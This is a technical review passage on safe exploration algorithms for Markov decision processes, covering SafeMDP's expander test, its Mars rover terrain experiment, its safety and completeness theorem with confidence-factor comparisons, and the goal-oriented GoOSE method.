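Without the expander test, the agent in the corridor would drive to square 0 because it has by far the widest interval. No reading there could certify square 5 as safe. The agent would probably need several readings to bring the width at square 0 below that at square 3, and it would measure square 1 next. Without the test, an agent has to learn its whole safe set to a similar accuracy before it makes progress at the border, and each time the set grows, it has more states to learn.

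Measurements can be wasted beside clearly unsafe ground as well as in the interior of the safe set. At the foot of a cliff, the agent may not know whether a square is comfortably safe or only just safe, but measuring it would not certify the cliff as safe in either case.

The test depends on a well-chosen Lipschitz constant L. If L is too small, nearly every state passes and the agent behaves much as it would without the test. If L is too large, few states pass and exploration ends early. Neither error can lead the agent into an unsafe state when it uses L only to find expanders and certifies states from the GP, as it did on the Mars terrain.

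A more basic weakness is that SafeMDP's test ignores which moves are possible, so it counts any uncertified state within range, even one that the agent could never reach or never leave. The agent may therefore take readings at the rim of a crater to certify the floor, even if it could never climb back out. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) avoid this in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm keeps SafeMDP's loop but replaces the GP with a local weighted average of the readings. A state counts as an expander only if one move from it leads to a state outside the safe set that, judging by the upper bounds, could still turn out to be safe, reachable and returnable. Once the upper bounds rule out every route out of the crater, the agent no longer measures the rim to certify the floor. When no expanders remain, the agent measures the most uncertain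 state in the safe set, because accurate values everywhere help it when it goes on to collect rewards.

### Long walks between measurements

SafeMDP ignores distance when it chooses a target. Suppose the safe set is a corridor 100 metres long with equally uncertain ground at both ends, and each end needs ten readings. A reading at one end narrows the intervals there, which leaves the other end more uncertain, so the agent drives across. If this repeats, the agent crosses the corridor 19 times and covers 1,900 metres, although it would need to cross only once if it finished one end first.

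A reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper for the 2016 NIPS conference warned of this problem, saying that the robot might oscillate between two distant extremes. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the choice "can lead to long paths between measurements within the safe region". Their theorem limits the number of measurements but not the number of steps. Murali and colleagues limit the steps for their own algorithm by multiplying the number of measurements by D, the largest shortest-path distance between any two states in the safe set. This allows for the robot crossing the whole safe set before every measurement. On an open grid of 120 by 70 squares where the robot can move in four directions, D is 188.

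Two changes would reduce the walking. The agent could take readings along the way, as Murali and colleagues' agent does. SafeMDP measures only at the target, but its confidence intervals would remain valid with the extra readings. The GP would grow larger and take longer to update. The agent could also prefer nearby expanders. This would not affect safety, which depends on which states the agent enters and not on their order, but the proof of complete exploration would have to be adapted to ensure that the agent still eventually measures distant expanders.

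### The Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation of real Martian terrain. They took the heights from one-metre-resolution digital terrain models made with HiRISE, a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The area measures 120 by 70 metres and lies at latitude −30.6° and longitude 202.2°. Each square metre is one state, giving 8,400 in total, and the rover can move up, down, left or right from each.

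The setting follows Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which used squares 20 metres wide. Each of those squares covers the area of 400 of the new ones, so the finer map keeps ridges and hollows that the coarser one would average out. According to Turchetta and colleagues, the earlier test needed subsampled or smoothed data to get good results, while SafeMDP could use the raw heights because a GP allows for noisy measurements.

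The rover starts on fairly level ground at the top centre of the map. It cannot climb the hill to its right, and it could enter the crater in the bottom right corner but not leave. A good explorer should cover the plain and avoid the hill and the crater.

The safety feature of a move is the height difference H(s) − H(s′), which is negative for a climb. The rover's limit of 30° is a rise of 0.58 metres over one metre. Turchetta and colleagues set the threshold at 25°, so h = −tan 25° ≈ −0.47 metres. This leaves a safety margin of 11 centimetres, about one and a half times the assumed measurement noise's standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres.

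The safety constraint limits only how steeply the rover climbs, so descending a cliff counts as safe. Only the requirement of a safe way back can rule out such a descent, and it doesn't if there is a gentler route back up. A real rover would need a second constraint on how steeply it may descend.

### From heights to slopes

The GP on heights also gives a mean and a variance for every move. It has a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 5/2, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres, and a lengthscale of 14.5 metres, which is the distance over which heights remain strongly correlated.

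With these settings, two neighbouring heights have a prior correlation of 0.996. The agent may be wrong about either height by 10 metres or more, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.89 metres. The confidence factor was fixed at β_t = 2, which by SafeMDP's formula gives an interval of √2 ≈ 1.41 standard deviations on either side, or ±1.26 metres for any move. The lower end of this interval is well below −0.47, so the agent still cannot certify a move.

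If the agent measures the heights of two adjacent squares and finds both at the prior mean, the standard deviation of the height difference between the second square and the next one in line falls to 0.22 metres. The interval shrinks to ±0.32 metres, and the agent can certify the move in both directions.

On sloping ground, a descent can be easier to certify than the climb back. Suppose the second square is 0.4 metres lower than the first. The GP predicts that the next step will drop by about 0.38 metres, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.70. The climb back has the same interval with the signs reversed, from −0.70 to −0.06. The agent can certify the descent at once but not the climb, even if the true rise is 0.4 metres and the rover could manage it. Until the agent has more data or knows another way up, it can't be sure of getting back, which is why the returnable set matters so much on this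 terrain.

The result in this example also depends heavily on the lengthscale. If it were 10 metres instead of 14.5, the same two readings on level ground would leave a standard deviation of 0.41 metres and an interval of ±0.58 metres, and the agent could not certify the next square. Turchetta and colleagues write that, because the grid resolution was limited, they had to tune the parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, and that more cautious values would also work on a finer grid.

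One of the conference's reviewers asked how to set the lengthscale and noise when the heights are unknown, and how sensitive safety is to the choice. This seems to be the most serious objection to the experiment. A rover on unmapped ground cannot try several lengthscales and keep the one that works, because a lengthscale that is too long makes the confidence intervals too narrow, and a failed trial may destroy the rover. Orbital images or data from similar terrain could supply a reasonable value, but the experiment did not include a test of how well that would work.

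The fixed confidence factor weakens the guarantee further. Turchetta and colleagues chose it to make each iteration safe, not the whole run, and note that Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. A guarantee for the whole run would use up some of the allowed failure probability at every step beyond the known safe set. If the GP model is right, a lower bound 1.41 standard deviations below the mean leaves about an 8% chance that the true value for a single move is below the bound. The chance is about 2% if β_t = 2 was meant as two full standard deviations. Either figure would be alarming if it applied independently at each of several hundred iterations. But most moves on gentle ground are probably far from the threshold, so the true value can fall below the bound and still be safe.

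### SafeMDP and its four baselines

Turchetta and colleagues compared SafeMDP with random exploration and with three methods that each lack one of its parts. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted its first unsafe action. The iteration limit allows about one reading for every 16 squares. The accuracy ε was the standard deviation of the noise times β, or 0.15 metres.

| Method | What it leaves out | Outcome |
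|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | nothing | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe action |
| No expanders | the expander test | safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
| Non-ergodic | the requirement of a way back | soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Unsafe | the safety threshold | drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action |
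| Random | any model of safety or choice of target | attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

SafeMDP covered the plain around the crater without trying to enter it. Some moves nearer the crater were also safe, but the GP would have needed more data to certify them. The run therefore shows rapid exploration, but not the complete exploration the theorem guarantees.

The method without expanders samples the most uncertain safe move anywhere, an approach that Turchetta and colleagues trace to earlier work on safe active learning. It had the same safety rules and number of readings as SafeMDP, so the gap between them is good evidence that the expander test reduces the number of measurements needed. The gap is weaker evidence about driving distance, because the comparison counts iterations, not metres travelled.

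The non-ergodic rover never attempts a climb that it estimates to be too steep, but it can drive down a slope and then have no move certified as safe towards its next target. This answers another reviewer's question about why an agent needs to be able to return if it is always in a safe state.

The unsafe method's failure is less obvious, because the method does check that the rover can get back. But it checks this with a model of the rover's moves that treats Mars as flat, so the rover seems able to leave the crater in any direction. Requiring a way back protects the rover only if the return path must also be safe.

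These comparisons show that SafeMDP needs all of its parts, but not that it beats a rival method. Two reviewers regretted that the paper did not compare it with Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, since the experiment borrows their setting and the paper claims that SafeMDP needs much less computation. One remarked that the experiments show only that the method's own components matter. That criticism seems fair, though the random and unsafe baselines show that exploration without a safety model achieves little on such terrain.

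The GitHub user befelix provides the code for the experiment in *SafeMDP*, with the Mars test in the directory examples/mars/. A smaller program, examples/sample.py, draws a random world from a GP and shows what the algorithm explores. The code relies on GPy, a Python library for Gaussian processes. Anyone with the terrain data could use the code to rerun the test with other lengthscales and confidence factors, which would partly answer the reviewer's question about sensitivity.

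### Later runs on similar ground

The SNO-MDP paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, ran SafeMDP again as a baseline. Its map has 40 by 30 squares, about a seventh as many as the original, and its rover can also stay where it is. A state counts as unsafe if the slope there exceeds 25°, whatever the direction of travel, so no slope is safe in only one direction, as some were in the 2016 test. SafeMDP again took no unsafe action. It collected a reward of 0.34, less than SNO-MDP, as expected, since SafeMDP is not designed to maximize reward.

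The SNO-MDP test adds less independent evidence than a test at a second site would. The paper gives the location as 30°6′ south and 202°2′ east. These look very much like the coordinates of the 2016 site, 30.6° south and 202.2° east, with the decimals read as minutes of arc. Taken literally, they are about 30 kilometres from that site. Murali and colleagues also use HiRISE data, from a crater at roughly 31° south and 202° east, so all three tests come from one small region of Mars.

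Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with SNO-MDP, which certifies states from GP intervals much as SafeMDP does, on a 40-by-40 grid with the limit at 29° and a sixth of the squares unsafe. SNO-MDP entered an unsafe state once while expanding its safe set. Murali and colleagues had chosen its parameters themselves, after finding in a separate synthetic test that they could not reproduce its published results with the published values. The violation may therefore reflect those parameters more than the algorithm. But a rover's operators would also have to choose parameters for unmapped ground, and a poor choice could also lead to a violation.

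## What the safety and completeness theorem proves

SafeMDP comes with a proof that the agent stays safe and explores completely. The proof is essentially sound under its assumptions, but it allows exploration to take an enormous number of measurements. The published experiments also do not use the settings the proof requires.

### The states the agent should find

Turchetta and colleagues define the goal of exploration by asking which states an agent could certify if it knew r to within ε throughout its safe set. From a set S, Lipschitz continuity would certify

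R_ε^safe(S) = S ∪ { s : r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }

This is SafeMDP's certification rule with r(s′) − ε in place of the lower bound l_t(s′). The agent must also be able to enter and leave, so one round of expansion gives

R_ε(S) = R_ε^safe(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret(R_ε^safe(S), S)

R̄_ε(S_0) is the set reached by starting from the seed S_0 and applying R_ε repeatedly until it adds no new states. Setting ε = 0 gives R̄_0(S_0), which contains the states an agent with exact knowledge would certify.

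One example is a corridor of squares one unit apart, with moves in both directions, h = 0, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and square 0 as the seed. The limits in the table come from the previous square, which is the most favourable source in every row.

| Square | True r | Lower limit with exact knowledge | Lower limit with accuracy 0.1 | In R̄_0.1(S_0) | In R̄_0(S_0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | seed | seed | yes | yes |
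| 1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.05 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | no | no |

Exploration is complete if the agent ends up with squares 0 to 2, whether or not it also adds square 3. It never adds square 4, although both the square and the drive to it are safe.

Both sets depend on L as well as on the terrain. With L = 1.6, a Lipschitz step from square 0 would give square 1 a lower limit of −0.1, and both sets would shrink to the seed. When L is set this much too high, the theorem is still true but nearly worthless, because an agent that never moved would count as having explored completely.

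### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the SafeMDP paper makes these assumptions:

- The safety feature r has Lipschitz constant L and a squared norm of at most B.
- The seed is safe, and safe paths within it connect all its states.
- The measurement noise has mean zero given everything that came before, and never exceeds σ in size.
- The agent uses the confidence factor β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits has r(s) ≥ h. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a number of measurements t_0 ≤ t* after which

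R̄_ε(S_0) ⊆ Ŝ_(t_0) ⊆ R̄_0(S_0)

Here t* is the smallest whole number t that satisfies

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C · |R̄_0(S_0)| / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + σ⁻²)

The vertical bars denote the number of states in the set. The constant C is valid for a prior variance of at most 1.

The information capacity γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about r. Measuring at a list of states A, which may include repeats, provides ½ ln det(I + σ⁻²K_A), where K_A is the covariance matrix of r at those states, and γ_t is the maximum over all lists of length t. It stays small if the kernel makes the values of r at different states strongly correlated, because a few measurements then provide almost all the information, and grows large if the values are nearly independent.

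The theorem assumes bounded noise, but the paper's description of the problem uses Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not cover the problem as described. This is easy to repair with later confidence factors, which allow Gaussian noise.

### Why the agent stays safe

The proof begins by showing that the confidence intervals contain the true values at all states and times at once. Since r is fixed, the noise is the only source of randomness. The posterior mean can differ from r(s) because it shrinks towards the prior mean of zero where data are scarce, and because the readings are noisy. If the norm of r is at most √B, the shrinkage error is at most √B posterior standard deviations.

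The noise error is harder to control because the agent decides where to measure based on earlier readings, so an early error influences which data it collects later. SafeMDP relies on a bound by Srinivas and colleagues, but the later proof in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) shows the mechanism more clearly. It bounds the size of the accumulated noise, scaled using the kernel matrix, with an inequality that holds for all t simultaneously and for any way of choosing the next state from past data. The bound contains the logarithm of a determinant much like the one in γ_t, which is why the information capacity appears in the confidence factor. Noise can distort the estimate in more ways when the readings can reveal more separate things.

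If all the intervals are correct, a Lipschitz step certifies only safe states, since h ≤ l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ r(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≤ r(s). The set S_t also contains a path between any two states in Ŝ_t. The agent plans its drives within S_t, so it passes only through safe states.

The only source of chance is the confidence intervals, so the probability of failure does not grow with each move. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs are safe throughout, however long they last. The completeness result depends on the same intervals, so both parts of the theorem hold together with probability 1 − δ.

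### Why exploration finishes

Consider a stretch of measurements during which Ŝ_t does not grow. No new expanders can appear, since they come only from states that have just joined Ŝ_t. The agent always measures the widest expander. Each interval it measures during the stretch is therefore at least as wide as the widest that remains at the end. Wide intervals mean informative measurements, and the total information cannot exceed γ_t. In symbols, summing over the measurements τ in the stretch,

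Σ w_τ(s_τ)² ≤ 4β_t Σ σ_(τ−1)(s_τ)² ≤ C β_t γ_t

The first inequality holds because an interval is at most 2√β_t posterior standard deviations wide. The second holds because each measurement contributes ½ ln(1 + σ⁻² σ_(τ−1)(s_τ)²) to the information. After T measurements without growth, the squared width of the widest expander is therefore at most C β_t γ_t / T. This bound falls to ε² when T reaches C β_t γ_t / ε².

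At that point, either the set grows or Ŝ_t already contains all of R̄_ε(S_0). Suppose some state of R̄_ε(S_0) is missing from Ŝ_t. Then another round of expansion from Ŝ_t would add at least one new state s, and some s′ in Ŝ_t satisfies r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. If s is not yet certified, s′ is an expander, because its upper bound is at least r(s′). As an expander, s′ has an interval no wider than ε, so l_t(s′) is at least r(s′) − ε, which is enough to certify s. The same argument certifies every state on the way back from s, so s joins the safe ergodic set.

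The set Ŝ_t can grow only a limited number of times. A correct lower bound never exceeds the true value, so the agent certifies only states it could also certify with exact knowledge, and Ŝ_t stays inside R̄_0(S_0). The seed already contains at least one of these states, so the set can grow at most |R̄_0(S_0)| − 1 times. If T is set using the values of β_t and γ_t at t*, then |R̄_0(S_0)| stretches of T measurements are enough, which matches the theorem's bound up to rounding. Turchetta and colleagues let T vary with t, which complicates the indices but leads to the same bound.

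The proof closely follows SafeOpt's. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* extends SafeOpt's proof to several safety features. In the extended proof, a point needs a safety certificate for each feature, and the certificates may come from different measured points. The same extension should work for SafeMDP, for example with a rover that has separate limits on climbing and descending.

The theorem is useful only if t* is finite, which requires β_t γ_t to grow more slowly than t. Because β_t itself contains γ_t, the product grows like γ_t² ln³ t. Turchetta and colleagues point out that γ_t grows more slowly than t for many common kernels, but this is not quite enough to keep the product below t. For the Matérn kernel of the Mars test on a continuous two-dimensional area, the growth rate that Chowdhury and Gopalan quote gives γ_t of order t^(6/11) ln t, and its square outgrows t. The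 theorem still gives a finite t* because the number of states is finite. With n states of prior variance 1, γ_t is at most (n/2) ln(1 + t/(nσ²)), which is logarithmic in t whatever the kernel.

The theorem bounds the number of measurements rather than the number of moves. SNO-MDP's version bounds the number of time steps, so it has an extra factor for the length of a trip across the MDP.

### Whether another algorithm could find more

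Turchetta and colleagues describe R̄_ε(S_0) as the largest set that any algorithm can classify as safe without visiting unsafe states. This is right for an algorithm whose only information is r to accuracy ε on its safe set and the Lipschitz constant L. The simplest case, in which the algorithm has the exact values of r on a set S, shows why. Let f be the function that equals r on S and, at every other state s, equals the highest value of r(s′) − L·d(s, s′) over all s′ in S. Then f has Lipschitz constant L and lies below h at every state outside R_0^safe(S). The algorithm can't rule out that f is the true safety function, so it can't certify any of those states as safe.

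But SafeMDP also assumes a norm bound, which rules out many functions that Lipschitz continuity allows. For example, suppose three squares lie in a row, one unit apart, with kernel exp(−d²/8) and h = 0. The norm bound is B = 4, which implies L = 1. All three squares have r = 0.95, and the first two form the seed. A Lipschitz step gives the third square a lower bound of −0.05, which is below h, so R̄_0(S_0) is just the seed. Using the kernel distance instead raises the lower bound only to −0.02.

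The GP does better because it combines the two known values. Given exact values on the seed, it predicts 0.75 at the third square, with a standard deviation of 0.295. Without noise, r must lie within √B = 2 standard deviations of the prediction, so r is at least 0.16 there and the square is certainly safe. An algorithm could certify it after averaging enough readings at the first two squares.

R̄_0(S_0) is therefore a fair standard for algorithms that expand the safe set by Lipschitz steps, but it does not limit all algorithms. An agent that certifies states directly from the GP can certify states outside R̄_0(S_0) without making a mistake.

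### The confidence factors in one notation

The papers on safe exploration define β_t in different ways, and some of the differences change the width of the intervals. In SafeMDP's notation, the interval extends √β_t posterior standard deviations either side of the mean, and B bounds the squared norm. The choice based on Srinivas and colleagues is then

√β_t = √(2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ))

and the choice of Chowdhury and Gopalan is

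√β_t = √B + σ √(2(γ_(t−1) + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Chowdhury and Gopalan write β_t for the whole right-hand side and B for a bound on the norm. Their factor removes the constant 300 and also narrows the interval by a factor of roughly ln^(3/2) t. It allows sub-Gaussian noise, which includes Gaussian noise and takes large values about as rarely.

The improvement comes with a condition. As Fiedler and colleagues explain, the GP formulas must use a noise variance of at least 1, even if the real noise is much smaller. SafeMDP's GP uses σ². For a GP with noise variance σ² below 1, Fiedler and colleagues give a factor that becomes

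√β_t = √B + √(ln det(I + σ⁻²K_t) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The agent can compute this from the measurements it has made, without γ_t. The logarithm is at most 2γ_t, so the factor is at most √B + √(2γ_t + 2 ln(1/δ)). Real-β-SafeOpt, a variant of SafeOpt, uses recent bounds of this kind and so keeps the theoretical guarantee. Research on sharper bounds continues. For example, *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) describes a general bandit algorithm that can run with different confidence bounds, including Chowdhury and Gopalan's.

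The later MDP papers misapply the 2017 result. Turchetta and colleagues give GoOSE the factor B + 4σ√(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where B bounds the norm, but keep the noise variance σ² in the GP. The theorem they cite does not support this combination, which fails when the sensor is accurate. As σ approaches zero, the factor shrinks to B. With B = 1, the interval at a state after one reading would extend about one noise standard deviation either side of the reading, and Gaussian noise falls outside that range about a third of the time.

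SNO-MDP has a different error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* defines β_t as the full number of standard deviations, as Chowdhury and Gopalan do, but then uses its square root in the interval. If the correct factor were 4, the agent would use 2. Both papers also have a lemma that assumes B bounds the squared norm, while its formula needs B to bound the norm itself. This is harmless if B is at least 1, because the norm is at most √B, which is then no larger than B. These errors are easy to correct, and they did not affect the experiments, which used fixed factors. But anyone who implements the formulas as printed could get intervals that are too narrow.

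### The bound in numbers

The table's example is an MDP with 100 states, all in R̄_0(S_0), with a prior variance of 1, B = 1, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then C = 8 / ln 101 ≈ 1.73, and t / (β_t γ_t) must reach about 17,300. Since the agent could take all its measurements at one state, γ_t is at least ½ ln(1 + 100t). The table uses this smallest possible value, so a realistic kernel would give larger numbers.

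| Confidence factor | Noise variance in the GP | √β_t after 525 measurements | t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP, 2016 | 0.01 | 1,138 | 7.4 × 10¹³ |
| GoOSE, as printed | 0.01 | 2.2 | 9.6 × 10⁵ |
| 2017 factor, as proved | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 × 10⁶ |
| Determinant factor, worst case | 0.01 | 5.1 | 6.6 × 10⁶ |

In the row with noise variance 1, σ² is also set to 1 in C and γ_t, and the posterior standard deviations are larger. A factor of 1.4 in that row is therefore not comparable with 1.4 elsewhere.

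At one measurement a minute, the limit is about 140 million years with the 2016 factor and more than 12 years with the determinant factor. The map in the Mars test had 84 times as many states as this example, and SafeMDP explored over 80% of its safely reachable area in 525 iterations.

At this scale the 2016 factor is too large to be useful. Even if the agent took all 525 measurements at a single state, its interval there would be about ±5. The norm bound already confines r to between −1 and 1 at every state, so the agent would learn nothing from that interval. With the determinant factor, the interval would be about ±0.02.

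Even the smaller figures in the table far exceed what the task requires. In SafeMDP's theory, the agent uses the GP only to bound r at states where it can measure directly, and a plain average could also provide these bounds. The average of 67 readings at a state differs from r(s) by more than 0.05 with probability below 0.0005. An agent that took 67 readings at every state it added and then expanded by Lipschitz steps would be safe and complete, with the same ε and δ, after at most 6,700 measurements. It would need L and σ, but no kernel or norm bound.

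The GP version also needs far fewer measurements than t*. After n readings at a state, the posterior standard deviation there is at most σ/√n, so the interval is no wider than ε once n reaches 4β_t σ²/ε². With the determinant factor and γ_t again at its smallest, this is about 120 readings per state, or 12,000 in total. Most of the 6.6 million therefore comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the widths through the total information and restarts the count whenever the set grows. GoOSE's proof counts the readings at each state but still bounds the widths through γ_t, so its bound has the same form.

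The theorem shows that SafeMDP is safe and eventually complete, but not that the GP makes exploration efficient. The GP should help when a measurement at one state reduces uncertainty about its neighbours, because the agent can then skip most of them, as it did on the Mars map, but the evidence for this is experimental.

### What is left of the guarantee in practice

The experiments replace the theoretical β_t with a constant. SafeMDP used 2, as did SNO-MDP in its synthetic test. GoOSE used 3, which Turchetta and colleagues attribute to the SafeMDP paper, although that paper used 2. The GoOSE paper multiplies the standard deviation by β_t in one place and by √β_t in another, so it is unclear whether the interval extends 3 standard deviations from the mean or about 1.7.

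With a constant factor, the rest of the safety proof still works. The Lipschitz step and the path argument keep the agent safe as long as the intervals are correct and it never loses a certificate. But the probability that the intervals are correct throughout the run is no longer known. For GoOSE's setting, if r were a random draw from the GP, a single lower bound would be too high with a probability of about 4% at √3 standard deviations and 0.1% at 3, compared with the 8% given earlier for SafeMDP.

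A constant factor could give a guarantee for a whole run if the GP is an accurate prior. With 100 states and 525 iterations, there are 52,500 lower bounds. To keep the probability of any failure within 0.05, each bound is allowed to fail with probability at most 0.05/52,500. This requires about 4.8 standard deviations, or β_t ≈ 23, which would have stopped the Mars rover early. In the earlier example of two level readings, the agent can certify the next square only if the factor is at most about 2.1 standard deviations. At 4.8, it would need more readings or the finer grid that Turchetta and colleagues suggest for cautious settings.

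If L is dropped from the certification rule, the safety guarantee still holds but the completeness proof fails. That proof uses the Lipschitz step to certify s from an accurate value at s′. Without that step, the agent might know r almost exactly throughout its safe set and still have a GP lower bound below h at the next state. An agent that accepted a certificate from either rule would avoid this problem and still find all of R̄_ε(S_0). The proof would need only one change, replacing |R̄_0(S_0)| with the total number of states.

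The effect of a wrong B depends on the confidence factor. In the 2016 factor, the term 2B contributes only 2 to a β_t of about 1.3 million after 525 measurements, so B could be a thousand times too small with little effect. In the later factors, √B adds directly to the number of standard deviations. If the true squared norm in the example were 25 instead of 1, the determinant factor should be 9.1, not 5.1. The sharper factors make exploration feasible, but they also make safety depend much more on B, which nobody knows how to obtain.

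A wrong kernel has the same effect as a wrong B, because the norm depends on the kernel. In an earlier example, a safety feature equal to 1 at one state and −1 at its neighbour had a squared norm of 17. If the agent assumes correlations that reach twice as far, with kernel exp(−d²/32), the squared norm of the same feature is 65. A bound of B = 20 would be valid with the first kernel but far too low with the second.

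Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) is a version of SafeOpt whose safety does not depend on the norm bound. The averaging agent described above does much the same for an MDP. An MDP algorithm could also use averages and L to decide where the agent may go, and use the GP only to decide where it should measure. An error in B or the kernel would then waste measurements but not send the agent into an unsafe state.

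## How GoOSE explores only what a goal requires

SafeMDP always measures the most uncertain expander, wherever it lies on the border of the safe set, so a rover that only needs to reach one rock outcrop also maps the ground behind it and on either side. A trip to a single destination would need little of the ground that SafeMDP explored in the Mars test.

Bandit algorithms can waste measurements in the same way. StageOpt, a successor of SafeOpt, expands its safe set before it starts to optimise. In a run that Turchetta and colleagues show, it takes many measurements close to the safety threshold even though the best option is clearly safe. Their algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), measures the safety feature only when the task depends on its value.

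### An oracle that ignores safety

GoOSE is an add-on to an existing algorithm, called the oracle, which pursues the task without accounting for safety. The oracle proposes a state to visit, and GoOSE determines whether the agent can go there safely. For a rover looking for ice, the oracle could be a standard optimisation method that proposes the square with the most promising ice content. The slope measurements needed for safety don't help this oracle find ice, so they are all overhead. If the rover has a fixed destination, the oracle proposes the same state every time.

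GoOSE assesses proposals with two operations on a set of states X:

p_t(X) = { s : l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in X }

o_t(X) = { s : u_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) − ε ≥ h for some s′ in X }

The pessimistic operator p_t is SafeMDP's certification rule. The optimistic operator o_t finds the states that could be certified from X if the values in X equaled their upper bounds minus a margin ε.

After applying an operator, GoOSE keeps only the states that the agent can reach and return from through states that passed, and it repeats both steps until the set stops growing. Using p_t gives the pessimistic safe set Ŝ_t, where the agent may go. Using o_t gives the optimistic safe set, written O_t here, which contains the states that could still turn out to be safe and safely connected. Both calculations start from the previous pessimistic set. Before the first measurement, O_t is the whole map.

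The exploration then runs as follows:

1. The oracle proposes a state s* from O_t.
2. If s* is in Ŝ_t, the agent goes there, takes the measurement the oracle needs, and returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE lists its targets, which are the states in O_t that have no certificate yet, and ranks them with a priority function.
4. It goes down the ranking to the first priority level with a target s′ that some state in Ŝ_t could certify. That state s must have a confidence interval wider than ε and satisfy u_t(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
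5. Among the states that could certify a target at this level, the agent measures the one with the widest interval. GoOSE then updates both sets.
6. If s* has joined Ŝ_t, the agent visits it. If s* has dropped out of O_t, the oracle proposes another state. Otherwise, GoOSE returns to step 3.

### The corridor again, with a destination

In the earlier corridor example, h = 0, L = 1, and the agent could safely use squares 0 to 4, whose upper bounds were 3.2, 3.0, 2.2, 2.3 and 1.8. Keep these values, but suppose the corridor also continues to the left of square 0, no square there has a certificate, and the agent's destination is square 7. The accuracy ε is 0.1, and targets fewer steps from the destination have higher priority.

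| Target | Steps to square 7 | Safe squares that could certify it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 1 | none |
| 5 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| −1 | 8 | 0 and 1 |

No safe square can be used to certify square 7 or square 6 in one step, so GoOSE moves down the ranking to square 5. The interval at square 3 has a width of 1.4 and the one at square 4 a width of 1.2, so the agent measures at square 3. SafeMDP would send the agent to square 0, where the interval has a width of 3.0 and a measurement could certify squares to the left, but no result there would bring the agent nearer to square 7.

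GoOSE can also rule out the destination without visiting it. Suppose further readings lower the upper bounds to 1.9 at square 3 and 1.05 at square 4. Square 5 then fails the optimistic test, since 1.05 − 1 − 0.1 is negative and the other squares are too far away. Squares 6 and 7 also drop out of O_t, because every route to them passes through square 5. The agent stops pursuing square 7 without having measured anything to the left of square 3.

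A state that has been ruled out may still be safe. Square 7 may be level, and since r(4) = 1.02, exact knowledge of r would have certified square 5. The margin excludes such borderline cases because the agent could otherwise keep measuring forever. If r(4) were exactly 1, no finite number of noisy readings could reliably settle whether it certifies square 5.

### When the loop can stall

When GoOSE uses the Lipschitz constant, it always has a useful state to measure until the proposed state s* either enters Ŝ_t or leaves O_t. If s* is in O_t but not in Ŝ_t, there must be a target at the edge of Ŝ_t that passes the optimistic test and fails the pessimistic one. The state in Ŝ_t whose upper bound lets this target pass the optimistic test has a lower bound more than ε below that upper bound, so GoOSE may still measure that state.

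The experiments lack this property, because they drop L and judge safety directly from the GP's intervals. If the agent in the earlier row of three squares, with kernel exp(−d²/8), knows that r = 0.38 on the first two, the GP predicts 0.30 at the third with a standard deviation of 0.295. An interval of two standard deviations then runs from −0.29 to 0.89, so the third square is neither certified nor ruled out, and more readings at the first two would not change that. A program that followed the printed loop would run forever without taking a measurement, so it needs an extra rule that drops a proposal when no expander remains.

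### Choosing the priorities

The priority function determines where the agent looks first. Turchetta and colleagues recommend assigning each move a weight and ranking targets by the smallest total weight of any path from them to s* within O_t. A target with no such path gets the lowest possible priority. As readings rule out states, the ranking takes into account the detours around them, which a ranking by straight-line distance would ignore. If a ridge blocks the direct route, GoOSE starts exploring towards the ends of the ridge as soon as the upper bounds exclude the squares along it.

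The move costs can reflect something other than physical distance. If moves between similar states have low costs, the path follows states where measuring one makes it easy to certify another as safe. Another suggestion is to give a state a low cost if measuring it would be informative about s*.

For finding a short safe path from a start to a goal, they add the cost of getting to the target. Write c(a, b; X) for the cost of the cheapest path from a to b through the set X. The priority of a target s is then

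−[ min c(start, s′; Ŝ_t) + κ · c(s, goal; O_t) ]

where the minimum is over the states s′ from which one move leads to s. (The published formula lacks the brackets, and read literally it would favour targets far from the goal.) The path to s′ uses only certified ground, while the path from s to the goal is a hopeful estimate. The factor κ is greater than 1, so the remaining distance counts for more than the distance already covered.

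Suppose one target is 12 steps from the start and 6 from the goal, and another is 4 from the start and 12 from the goal. With κ = 1, the totals are 18 and 16, so the agent would investigate the target near the start, which lies on the shorter route. With κ = 2, which doubles the weight on distance to the goal, the totals are 24 and 28, so the agent would choose the target near the goal. It is then likely to find a path early, though perhaps not the shortest one.

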